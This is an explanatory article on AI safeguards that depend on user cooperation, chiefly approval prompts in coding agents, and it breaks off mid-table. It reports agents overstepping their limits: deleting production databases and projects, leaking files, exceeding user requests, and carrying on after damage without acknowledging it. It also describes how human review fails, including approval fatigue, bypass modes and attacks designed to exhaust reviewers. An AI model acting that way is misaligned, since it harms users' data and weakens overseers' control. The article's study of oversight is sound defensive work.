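# AI safeguards that depend on users' cooperation, and what happens when users stop

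## What it means for a safeguard to depend on its users

An AI safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance that an AI system will cause harm. For example, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, companies scan conversations for signs of abuse, and many chatbots display a note in small print advising users to check the answers. Refusals and scans work without users' cooperation, but the note works only if users read it and then check the answers.

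A *user-dependent safeguard* is a protection that works only if the user, or another company using the model, takes or keeps taking some action. A common example is the approval prompt in a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a computer for the user. Many of these agents can pause before running a command and wait for the user to click "approve". The prompt works as a safeguard only if the user reads the command and would refuse a bad one.

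An *automatic safeguard* works without any action by the user. The same agent can run in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer that limits what its commands can reach, so that a destructive command does little damage even when nobody is watching. The distinction between the two kinds is not always clear, because somebody may still have to set up an automatic safeguard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. A good default (the setting that applies if the user changes nothing) can spare the user most of that work.

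*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the burden of overseeing AI agents currently falls almost entirely on users. Industry guidelines and on-screen notices urge them to audit, review and double-check, but according to the paper, the tools for doing this well are virtually absent. It is a position paper, though chatbot users will recognise the notices it describes.

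### What people have to do

At a minimum, a safeguard that depends on its users needs someone to switch it on and leave it on. Parental controls, for example, restrict nothing until a parent finds them and sets them up. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, may come with a safety filter, but the person running the model can remove it.

Other safeguards need users' repeated attention, as with approval prompts or a partly automated car whose driver must keep watching the road. Some need truthful answers. Asking for a user's age at sign-up, for example, separates children from adults only if children give their real age. Others need people to report problems by pressing a thumbs-down button or filling in a form. Unlike the other kinds of cooperation, a report seldom helps on the occasion that prompted it. It protects later users if someone at the company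 reads it and acts on it.

These demands also differ in how often they recur. Switching on a setting takes one decision, but reading every prompt from a busy coding agent may take a hundred in a morning, and a person who was willing to switch on the setting may not keep reading the prompts.

### How cooperation fails

Users often never start cooperating with a safeguard. Some parents, for example, leave a control off because they have not heard of it rather than because they have rejected it. Turning it on by default would cover their families without anyone having to persuade them.

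Even when users cooperate at first, repetition can reduce their cooperation. Psychologists call this habituation. *Habituation to pain* gives the standard definition, which Rankin and colleagues set out in 2009, as "a behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation" and not from tired senses or muscles. A user who could easily read a prompt but no longer bothers may well have habituated. It is not habituation if the user's eyes are too sore to read it.

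"Approval fatigue" is a slightly misleading name for what happens when users who have seen many requests start approving them without examining them. Weariness may play a part, but the behaviour looks more like habituation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records that the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its agent approve 97% of permission prompts, but that rate does not establish approval fatigue, because most of those prompts probably concern safe commands.

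Habituation is so basic that biologists look for it in plants, and *Learning in Plants* lists its features. It sets in faster when signals are weak or come in quick succession, and it spreads to similar signals. The response recovers after a long break. A strong new signal can also restore it, but this effect fades if the new signal is repeated. If people respond to prompts in the same way, a long run of harmless prompts will dull their response to a dangerous one that looks the same, and a redesigned warning will regain their attention only temporarily.

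Habituation may not fully explain why users stop reading prompts. Reading a command takes judgement as well as reflex, and a user who has seen 500 harmless prompts has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) describes habituation as learning to ignore irrelevant stimuli, and reviews evidence that it can be specific to the setting where it was learned. People in an unfamiliar laboratory might therefore read prompts that they would approve without reading at their own desks, in which case an experiment there would overstate their usual attention.

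Working around a safeguard is a deliberate act. When American carmakers added a buzzer and light for unfastened seat belts in 1972, most people found ways to defeat them (Baker and Haddon, 1974, *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*). Anthropic's coding agent provides a command-line option that disables all its approval prompts, which the company describes as unsafe in most situations. Deliberate evasion like this tends to leave a trace in the settings, but an approval given out of habit looks the same in a log as a careful one.

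Finally, users can move to another product. Their risk goes with them, but the first company's figures no longer include them. Those figures may even improve if the people who left were the ones who disliked the safeguard most.

### Coverage and protection

Because a safeguard can lose people at several points, one number such as "half of families have turned it on" says little about how much harm it prevents. Three shares have to be multiplied. *Adoption* (a) is the share of the intended users who ever have the safeguard switched on. *Retention* (k) is the share of those adopters who still have it on at a later time. The third, r, is the share of risky occasions on which a user who has it on does their part: reads the prompt, watches the road, gives a true answer. Their product is *coverage*, the share of all risky occasions on which the safeguard is on and the user does what it requires:

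C = a × k × r

Doing one's part does not always prevent the harm, since a careful reader can still misjudge a command. If e is the chance that cooperation prevents the harm, then protection is

P = C × e

Many products also have a *backstop*, an automatic safeguard that catches some of what gets past the user. If the backstop catches a share b of harms and works independently of the user, harm occurs only when both fail, and

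total protection = 1 − (1 − P)(1 − b)

As an invented example, suppose that half of the intended users adopt a safeguard (a = 0.5) and 80% of them keep it (k = 0.8). Those who keep it do their part on 30% of risky occasions (r = 0.3), and doing so works 90% of the time (e = 0.9). Coverage is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.12, and protection is 0.12 × 0.9 = 0.108, or about 11%, even though none of the four inputs looks disastrous by itself. The table adds a backstop that catches 60% of harms.

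| Invented case | Protection from users (P) | Total with the backstop |
|---|---|---|
| Users cooperate as above | 10.8% | 64.3% |
| Users stop entirely | 0% | 60% |
| Every user cooperates every time | 90% | 96% |

With these inputs, if users stopped cooperating entirely, the total would fall from 64% to about 60%. Without the backstop, it would fall from 11% to zero. Doubling adoption, so that every intended user has the safeguard on at some point, would raise the total from 64% to about 69%. Improving the backstop from 60% to 70% instead would raise it to 73%.

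The total depends on the assumption of independence, which means that the backstop is as likely to catch a harm that the user missed as one that the user would have stopped. If users stop only harms that the backstop would have caught anyway, the total stays at 60%, and if they never stop the same harms as the backstop, it reaches about 71%. Attackers can also lower r. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks built to induce approval fatigue or to show the reviewer a harmless-looking summary. Such attacks lower r when the user's review is most needed.

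Public health researchers have reasoned similarly. In *Why Are Some Population Interventions for Diet and Obesity More Equitable*, Adams, Mytton and colleagues (2016) compare two ways of getting folic acid to women who are trying to conceive. A leaflet helps only those who see it, read it, understand it, buy the supplements and take them. Adding folic acid to all commercial wheat flour reaches nearly everyone who keeps eating products made with it. For illustration, they assume that a fifth of the remaining people drop out at each step. That would leave about 33 women in 100 after the leaflet's five steps, compared with 80 after a single step.

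### When the people who stop are the people at risk

Adoption and retention are based on numbers of people, while coverage is based on the number of risky occasions. Multiplying adoption by retention gives coverage only if people who keep the safeguard face about as many risky occasions as people who don't. There is often reason to doubt this. For example, a teenager in distress may be the most likely to find a way around a parental control, and a developer who runs an agent all day on important systems sees the most prompts and has the most reason to tire of them.

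Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 users meet 100 risky occasions between them, and that ten of the users account for 60 of those occasions. As before, 40 users have the safeguard on. If they are a fair cross-section, it is on for 40 occasions, and protection is again 11%. If all ten high-risk users have dropped it, the 40 who keep it come from the other 90, so it is on for only about 18 occasions and protection falls to roughly 5%. If all ten keep it, protection is nearly 20%. Adoption and retention are the same in all three, so readers can't tell the cases apart when a company publishes only the share of users with the setting switched on.

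Evidence from health policy gives some reason to expect that safeguards requiring effort from users will help better-off people more. Adams and colleagues point out that acting on advice takes time, money and mental energy, which better-off people have more of, and that small gaps at each step can multiply into large ones. If one group gets through each of five steps 90% of the time and another 80%, 59% of the first group finish and 33% of the second. *Public health policies and interventions to address health inequities in high-income countries* (Hayre, Canning and colleagues, 2026) combined 35 systematic reviews and found that measures demanding little individual effort reduced health gaps most consistently. Measures that demanded more effort could widen the gaps unless they were tailored to disadvantaged groups. The team rated only three of the reviews high in quality, and the reviews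 concern income and health, so the result supports only a suspicion about AI products.

### Telling a real decline from a change of users

The claim that people stop cooperating over time needs more evidence than it usually gets. The obvious test, comparing new users with experienced ones, can be badly misleading because the experienced group includes only people who stayed.

*Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) retells an example from Vaupel and Yashin. The rate at which released prisoners return to prison falls over time. This could happen because people mellow with age, but it could also happen if nobody changes. Suppose some ex-prisoners never reoffend and the rest are very likely to. The second group returns to prison early and drops out of the count, so the average rate falls.

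The average share of approval prompts that users examine could also fall because careful users leave. If 50 careful users examine 80% of their prompts and 50 hasty users examine 20%, the average is 50%. If 40 of the careful users give up on the product over the next six months because reviewing takes too long, the average among the remaining 60 is 30%. This decline would look like habituation, even though no individual has changed. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Anthropic's coding agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom. Growing trust would produce that pattern, but so would the departure of users who never wanted to give the agent that freedom.

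Averaging over different users can also hide a real decline. Lerman describes a study of Facebook in which people seemed to spend longer on each item as a session went on. Among sessions of equal length, people sped up towards the end, apparently skimming. The overall trend was misleading because people with long sessions read more slowly from the start and were the only ones left in the later minutes. Anyone measuring attention to warnings over a long working day could miss a decline for the same reason.

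The remedy is to follow the same people over time. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) did this for Reddit users, grouping them by the year they joined. Average comment length fell across the site, yet within every yearly group it rose after an initial drop. Longer-serving users had been about as active at the start as they would ever be, but activity appeared to grow with time on the site because less active users had left. As a simple further check, Lerman shuffles the order of each person's actions and redraws the chart. If the pooled trend remains, the order of events cannot have caused it.

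Even a good long-term record of the same people doesn't establish why their behavior changed. If they examine fewer prompts in month six, they may have become habituated, or the agent may have improved enough to deserve more trust. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an experiment, such as planting a dangerous request among routine ones and counting how many people stop it.

### Active and passive protection

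Injury researchers were arguing about user-dependent safeguards half a century ago, using different terms. William Haddon, a physician who had led the US government's first road-safety agency, and the epidemiologist Susan Baker distinguished *active* protection, which needs the individual's cooperation, from *passive* protection, which does not. In their example, a city can purify the public water supply, which is passive, or require people to boil their own water, which is active. They considered passive protection preferable "whenever feasible", and their leading example was the airbag, which needs no action from the person in the seat.

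Part of their argument is that the main cause of an injury need not be the best place to prevent it. Many crashes begin with a driver's mistake, but a well-designed guardrail saves lives without changing how people drive, whether the driver was drunk, was inexperienced or had a burst tyre. By the same argument, an AI harm that began with a careless click does not by itself call for a campaign against careless clicking.

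Although Baker and Haddon preferred passive measures, they wanted money to go where it would prevent the most injury, so a strong active measure could be a better choice than a weak passive one. In the notation above, the question is whether b is larger than P, and at what cost. Adams and colleagues place measures on a continuum according to how much effort people must make, and think that information campaigns may still be necessary in some cases. In response to the complaint that low-effort measures limit free choice, they argue that habit, price and availability already shape what people eat, so the choice was never as free as the complaint assumes. That is a fair reply about flour, but it is less convincing about a control whose whole purpose is to stop an adult from doing something lawful on their own computer.

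### The order in Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act contains a related ranking. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to manage the system's risks throughout its life, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 9*, a text consolidated as at 27 July 2026, requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". For risks that it cannot eliminate, the provider must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate. It must also give information and, where appropriate, training to deployers, the organisations that use the system.

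The sequence is to remove the risk by design, then mitigate, then inform, but information is required in every case, not only for the risk that the other measures leave behind. The sequence does not match Haddon's distinction exactly, because a control measure at the middle step may itself depend on users. Mitchell and colleagues note that, under the Act, human oversight is a primary way of reducing risk, and overseers are expected to stay alert to their own tendency to over-trust the machine. Paragraph 5 requires providers to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of a deployer, but it sets no minimum for how often anyone must act on a warning.

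Article 9 also does not bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products covered by the EU laws in Annex I. An ordinary chatbot or coding agent does not count as high-risk merely because it can do damage. Unless its use falls into one of those classes, Article 9 does not prevent its provider from starting with a warning label.

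## Approval prompts in coding agents

Approval prompts have been the usual protection against a coding agent that tries to delete the wrong files or send data to the wrong place. Most published measurements of how people respond to these prompts concern Anthropic's Claude Code, and Anthropic collected most of those measurements itself.

### What happens before a command runs

When a user tells a coding agent to fix a failing test, the agent's language model produces a command, and the surrounding software checks it before the computer runs it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code looks first for a saved rule that denies the command, then for one that requires a prompt, then for one that allows it, and applies the first match. Commands that only read, such as listing the contents of a folder, mostly run without a prompt. Otherwise, if no rule matches and the session is in Manual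 mode, the agent pauses and prompts the user.

The example in the documentation is `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. The prompt shows a short description, the command itself and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user has four options:

- "Yes" runs the command once.
- "Yes, and don't ask again" runs it and saves a rule. Here the rule covers `npm test` followed by anything, and it applies to later sessions anywhere in the same code repository.
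- "Yes, and switch to auto mode" runs it and hands most later decisions to a classifier, a second AI model that blocks commands it judges dangerous.
- "No" refuses the command and stops the agent, unless the user types a comment, in which case the agent carries on with the comment as guidance.

After the user approves a command, the software runs it and passes the output back to the model, which produces the next command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cycle can repeat hundreds of times in a session. Of the six agents the paper compared, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked before changing files in the user's project, while Codex, Cursor and OpenCode did not.

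A user who chooses the always-allow option in a hurry may never see that prompt again in the project. The risk also depends on how broad the resulting rule is. A rule for `git log` lets the agent read a project's history, but a rule for every `git` command also covers those that throw away unsaved work. A rule for Python lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes always-allow choices as a trade-off: they reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts.

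Users can also skip the prompts by starting the agent in bypass mode, which many call "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once"). The first time they do this, according to Anthropic, they see a warning and are asked to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without permission checks. Once they accept, later sessions don't show the warning. One decision, possibly made months earlier, can therefore replace all those the prompts would have required.

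Manual mode was the default in Claude Code until August 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default. The usage figures below are from before that change, when most people had to answer the prompts or take steps to avoid them.

### How often people approve

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By its August announcement, the figure had risen to the 97% mentioned earlier, so the share of prompts refused had more than halved.

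Neither figure measures how closely users read the prompts. If one prompt in a thousand showed a dangerous command, a user who refused every dangerous command and approved everything else would have an approval rate of 99.9%, compared with 100% for a user who approved everything without reading it. The 3% of refusals may have little to do with danger, because people also refuse commands that are unnecessary or take the wrong approach.

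The rise from March to August is hard to interpret too. If the agent improved in those months, more of its commands would have deserved approval. But users were also saving more rules that let routine commands run without a prompt, so the commands that still needed approval should have been riskier on average and refused more often. The people answering the prompts may also have changed.

Claude Code can present a plan for a whole task and wait for approval before changing anything. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans. That is 13 times the rate for single commands, so users don't approve everything they're shown.

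However, a plan is easier to judge than a command because it is in ordinary language, usually comes once per task, and concerns the result the user wants. Users also commonly reject a plan to improve it, by choosing "No, keep planning", so many of the 39% are probably requests for a better plan rather than refusals of a dangerous one.

*SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses logs of real sessions with several coding agents, provides some independent support for the idea that people save their attention for plans. Presenting a finished plan makes up 0.1% of the agents' actions in the logs, but 14.7% of their last actions before they stop and reply. According to the paper, this indicates that users often interrupt between planning and execution. However, an agent that has to wait for approval of its plan will stop there more often anyway.

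Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as permissive. These are probably shares of all users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

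According to another figure from June, 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That total combines very different choices, because saving a rule for `npm test` removes one kind of prompt and bypass mode removes nearly all of them. The share of interactive sessions that began in bypass mode, 25%, is more informative. Anthropic recommends the mode only in isolated environments, such as a container that walls the agent off from the rest of the computer, but it does not give the share of bypass sessions that ran in one. That share matters because a container replaces the prompts with another safeguard, which users who skip them on their ordinary computer don't have.

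### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic commissioned an experiment that planted dangerous commands among routine ones, and published the results in its August announcement. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, and they knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

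The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The other combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
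| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The human caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. At least one of them caught 943 commands (89.6%), so adding the human to the classifier raised the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points.

The human adds even less than the formula for independent safeguards would predict. If testers had caught the commands that the classifier missed at the same rate as they caught commands overall, they would have refused about 16 of the 116, and the two safeguards together would have caught 90.5%. They refused only six, a shortfall that is probably too large to be due to chance. The testers and the classifier mostly caught the same commands, perhaps because those were the most blatant.

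The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was justifying its decision to replace human approval with the classifier as the default. The test also differed from ordinary work in ways that could have raised or lowered the figure. Testers were not working on their own projects, so a careless approval did them no harm. But they knew they were being assessed, and a command inserted by researchers may have stood out more than a real agent's mistake, which often looks like a sensible next step. A developer working on a live database might do much better than 13.6%, but these results can't be used to estimate how much better.

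The announcement also gives no figures for how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in the experiment. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous commands. The 89% figure shows that the classifier was far better than the testers at stopping dangerous commands, but it doesn't measure how much work the classifier interrupted.

Habituation may not explain all of the decline from 17% to 5%. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people, and testers who click through prompts quickly may be overrepresented in the late group. Anthropic does not say how the researchers chose when to show the dangerous prompt, or how many testers had already seen 50 prompts.

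The experiment allows a rough estimate of how much the prompts protected ordinary users in mid-2026. If real users were as vigilant as the testers, and dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions, users would catch 13.6% of those commands in the three-quarters of sessions that did not begin in bypass mode. In the remaining quarter, the prompts could stop almost none. Overall, the prompts would stop about 10% of dangerous commands, or fewer if saved rules let some through. The true figure could be well above or below this, but the prompts would be a strong safeguard only if users behaved very differently outside the laboratory.

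### Fatigue and the other explanations

Approval fatigue within sessions explains at most a small part of the failure. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands that came early. If they had stayed that attentive throughout, the catch rate would have risen from 13.6% to only about 17%. The testers may have brought habits from years of clicking through dialogue boxes, but the experiment did not measure that.

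Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked practitioners how they decide on permission requests. The team interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the team thinks is probably an underestimate.

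One interviewee described a fairly typical case of habituation. This person worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Other interviewees had different reasons for paying less attention. One would not read anything when faced with a three-hour deadline. Another thought that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a fast tool. Several relied on a sandbox to limit the damage. In the survey, 31.8% of respondents watched less closely once an agent had proved reliable.

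These are mostly decisions rather than habits, and some of them are reasonable. Showing fewer prompts, or making the dangerous ones look different, might help someone who approves prompts out of habit, but it would do little for someone who has three hours to deliver the work and has decided not to read them.

Users probably overstate how carefully they review agents' requests, so it would be unwise to rely on their own accounts. In the same survey, 76.6% said that they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, far fewer than they should have if they had behaved that way. The comparison is imperfect because the samples were different, and Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people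 with strong opinions about agents.

People seem to want the final say over what agents do. Salerno and colleagues point out that participants in the study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) could write standing rules in advance and set most of them to "ask".

Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve its actions without close review, which suggests that general carelessness may not be the whole explanation. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how carefully they reviewed the code an agent wrote and how closely they looked at the actions it wanted to take. Overall, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code and 67% among the rest, a difference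 small enough to be due to chance.

Some of this may be because approval prompts show users too little. Developers reviewing code can usually see every changed line marked, but an approval prompt often shows a single raw command, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security* identifies as the least informative form of presentation. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. Reading such a prompt closely reveals little, so failing to do so is a minor lapse. Consistent with this, developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who inspected marked-up changes were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. But poor information cannot easily explain the results of Anthropic's experiment, where the danger was in the text of the prompt.

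Knowing about the risks does not seem to make users review actions more closely, either. Wu and colleagues found that 73% of their respondents knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Of these, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no incidents or concerns. The association remained after the team adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might have affected both how many incidents they heard about and how many actions they approved. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less close review than others for six of the seven types of action.

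That last result is discouraging because it suggests that coverage may be lowest where mistakes do the most harm. But it rests on self-reports from volunteers, and the team discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because respondents had finished suspiciously quickly. The survey can't establish why the better-informed developers were less careful, but it gives reason to doubt that publicising incidents would fix the problem.

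The most favourable explanation is that experienced users have found a better way to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. The share of sessions with full automatic approval rose from about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with about ten sessions did so in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts to when it stops), compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

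This is probably partly true. A person who had stopped paying attention altogether would not interrupt more often. Anthropic also found that among its staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, so people may have had good reason to trust it more.

But the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Part of it may reflect a change in how users reject commands. In Manual mode, they can refuse a command, and refusing without a comment stops the agent. With automatic approval, they aren't asked, so they have to interrupt instead. The rise in interruptions and the rise in automatic approval could also both reflect differences between users who stayed and those who left. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

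Users interrupt coding agents mainly to get better work out of them, and secondarily to catch dangerous actions. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Anthropic found that the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In Wu and colleagues' study, 65% of respondents named a misunderstood task as a main reason for stepping in, and 34% named a risky or destructive command.

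Interruptions also have to come in time. A user can stop an agent that is spending 20 minutes on the wrong approach, but not a deletion that takes a fraction of a second. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions by Anthropic's business customers and other developers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that figure relies on classifications by the company's own model. Only a check beforehand can prevent harm from those actions, and experienced users tend to give up such checks.

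There is strong evidence that people give most commands little scrutiny, but fairly weak evidence that fatigue is the main cause. Repetition makes some users less careful. Others are short of time, trust the agent, can't tell much from the prompt or rely on some other protection. Showing fewer prompts would therefore remove only one of the reasons users approve commands without reading them.

### When nobody stops the command

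To study what happens when these protections fail, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents overwriting, deleting or leaking files against the user's wishes. Most came from GitHub, where developers report software faults. Of the 290, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet led to harm.

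The team assigned each report one or more of three causes. Problems with the user's review were the least common, contributing to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt had not given enough information to judge by, with six reports involving both. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 reports, and failures in the software around it, such as filters that missed a dangerous command, contributed to 218.

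These counts can't show how much riskier it is to skip the prompts, because people report problems and rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong. Automatic approval contributed to 28% of the reports, and 25% of Claude Code sessions began in bypass mode. This very rough comparison gives no sign that sessions without approval prompts go wrong more often than others. It is rough because the reports cover 13 products over two years and include weaknesses that had harmed nobody.

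The reports are more useful for showing how a safeguard can lead people to stop using it. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. When a command fails in a sandbox, some agents ask to run it again outside, and repeated requests push users to disable the sandbox entirely. Prompts that people find too annoying can therefore lead them to turn off an automatic safeguard as well.

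Users often can't undo the damage. Of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could determine the outcome, 40% involved a permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to reverse. Most affected users (83%) noticed the harm immediately, but too late to prevent it. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

Some protection remains even in bypass mode. According to Anthropic, rules that deny a command still apply, and Claude Code still shows a prompt when it detects an attempt to delete something critical, such as the user's home folder. In a terminal, it sensibly refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. But the check covers only certain deletion commands and can miss some of those, and users can turn that prompt off too, with a setting whose name includes the words "even more dangerously". Users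 who skip the prompts have only their backups and any automatic safeguards they set up beforehand to protect them against most other mistakes.

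## Sandboxes, narrower permissions and automatic review in place of approval prompts

Developers of coding agents have four main ways to rely less on approval prompts. They can limit what the agent can reach, offer narrower permissions, let users write rules in advance, or have a second AI model review each action. All four spare the user some decisions while the agent works, but each still requires something of the user.

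### Sandboxes

Anthropic announced a sandbox for Claude Code in October 2025. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that sandboxed commands can change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. Both limits are needed because an agent with open network access could send the user's login keys to a stranger, and one with free access to the disk could break out of the sandbox. The user gets a prompt when a command tries to cross either limit.

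According to *Beyond Permission Prompts* (2025), a summary of the announcement, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing. That figure doesn't measure how much damage the sandbox prevented, and Anthropic's staff probably configure a sandbox better than most users would. The remaining prompts should be more informative, because they concern attempts to leave the sandbox rather than routine commands.

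Individual developers have to switch the sandbox on, and Anthropic warns that the built-in version covers only shell commands. The agent's file-editing tools, and any outside tools connected to it, still run directly on the user's computer. To confine these tools as well, the user has to run the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate Anthropic program called the sandbox runtime. The runtime needs a list of the folders the agent may change and the addresses it may contact. The access Anthropic recommends includes some files that Claude Code reads when it starts. The user has to exclude those files by hand, or a confined agent could edit them and change what runs outside the sandbox next time.

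In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database (the live data a business runs on) during a development task. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* attributes the deletion to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to live systems. The paper adds that products have no systematic way to narrow an agent's permissions after users have widened them.

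Users also have growing reasons to widen the limits. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine. A sandbox can keep an agent with this access away from unrelated files, but it can't stop the agent from misusing what it is allowed to reach. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs partly because of failures along permitted network routes.

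Some users get a sandbox without configuring one. Anthropic runs Claude Code's cloud sessions in isolated virtual machines with a default list of permitted addresses, and an organisation can impose the built-in sandbox on all its developers.

### Narrower permissions

If a user chooses "always allow" so that an agent can email one brochure, the rule may permit every future email, with any attachment, to anyone. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, present ConLeash, a tool that offers narrower choices, such as allowing attachments from one folder to one recipient. ConLeash allows later actions within the chosen boundary and prompts the user again when an action would cross it.

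Sixteen people took part in a test of ConLeash. Beforehand, three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to dismiss them. Each participant then supervised six recorded tasks, three with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts. In four of the six, the agent went beyond the user's request. Participants chose a scoped "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, and the unscoped version in 13.3% of their decisions with ordinary prompts.

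People therefore seem willing to grant narrower permissions when a prompt offers them. This is weaker evidence of safety, because when the agent crosses a boundary, the same people have to answer another prompt, and most of them don't read prompts carefully. The setting was also artificial, because a researcher moderated each session by video call and the recorded tasks didn't touch participants' own files.

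Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 times the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. Claude Code's auto mode caught six, and ordinary "always allow" rules caught none. In one case, auto mode let an agent working on one project delete a folder belonging to another.

That comparison makes ConLeash look somewhat better than it is, because many of the boundary crossings, which made up a fifth of the agents' 1,435 actions, were probably harmless. If ConLeash asked about every crossing it detected, users would get five or six prompts per session. That is far fewer than if it asked about every action, but enough for habituation to remain a concern.

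ConLeash also lets users write absolute constraints in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending a tax form to anyone. A constraint that works needs the user's attention only once. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 constraints that participants wrote, and the three failures involved vague instructions such as "don't touch my photos".

### Rules written in advance

In August 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested whether such rules protect people who don't work in software. In the experiment, 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, including sorting email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

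One group approved or refused every action. In the second, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. Before the day began, each member of the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

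| How people supervised the assistant | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| AI model referred some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
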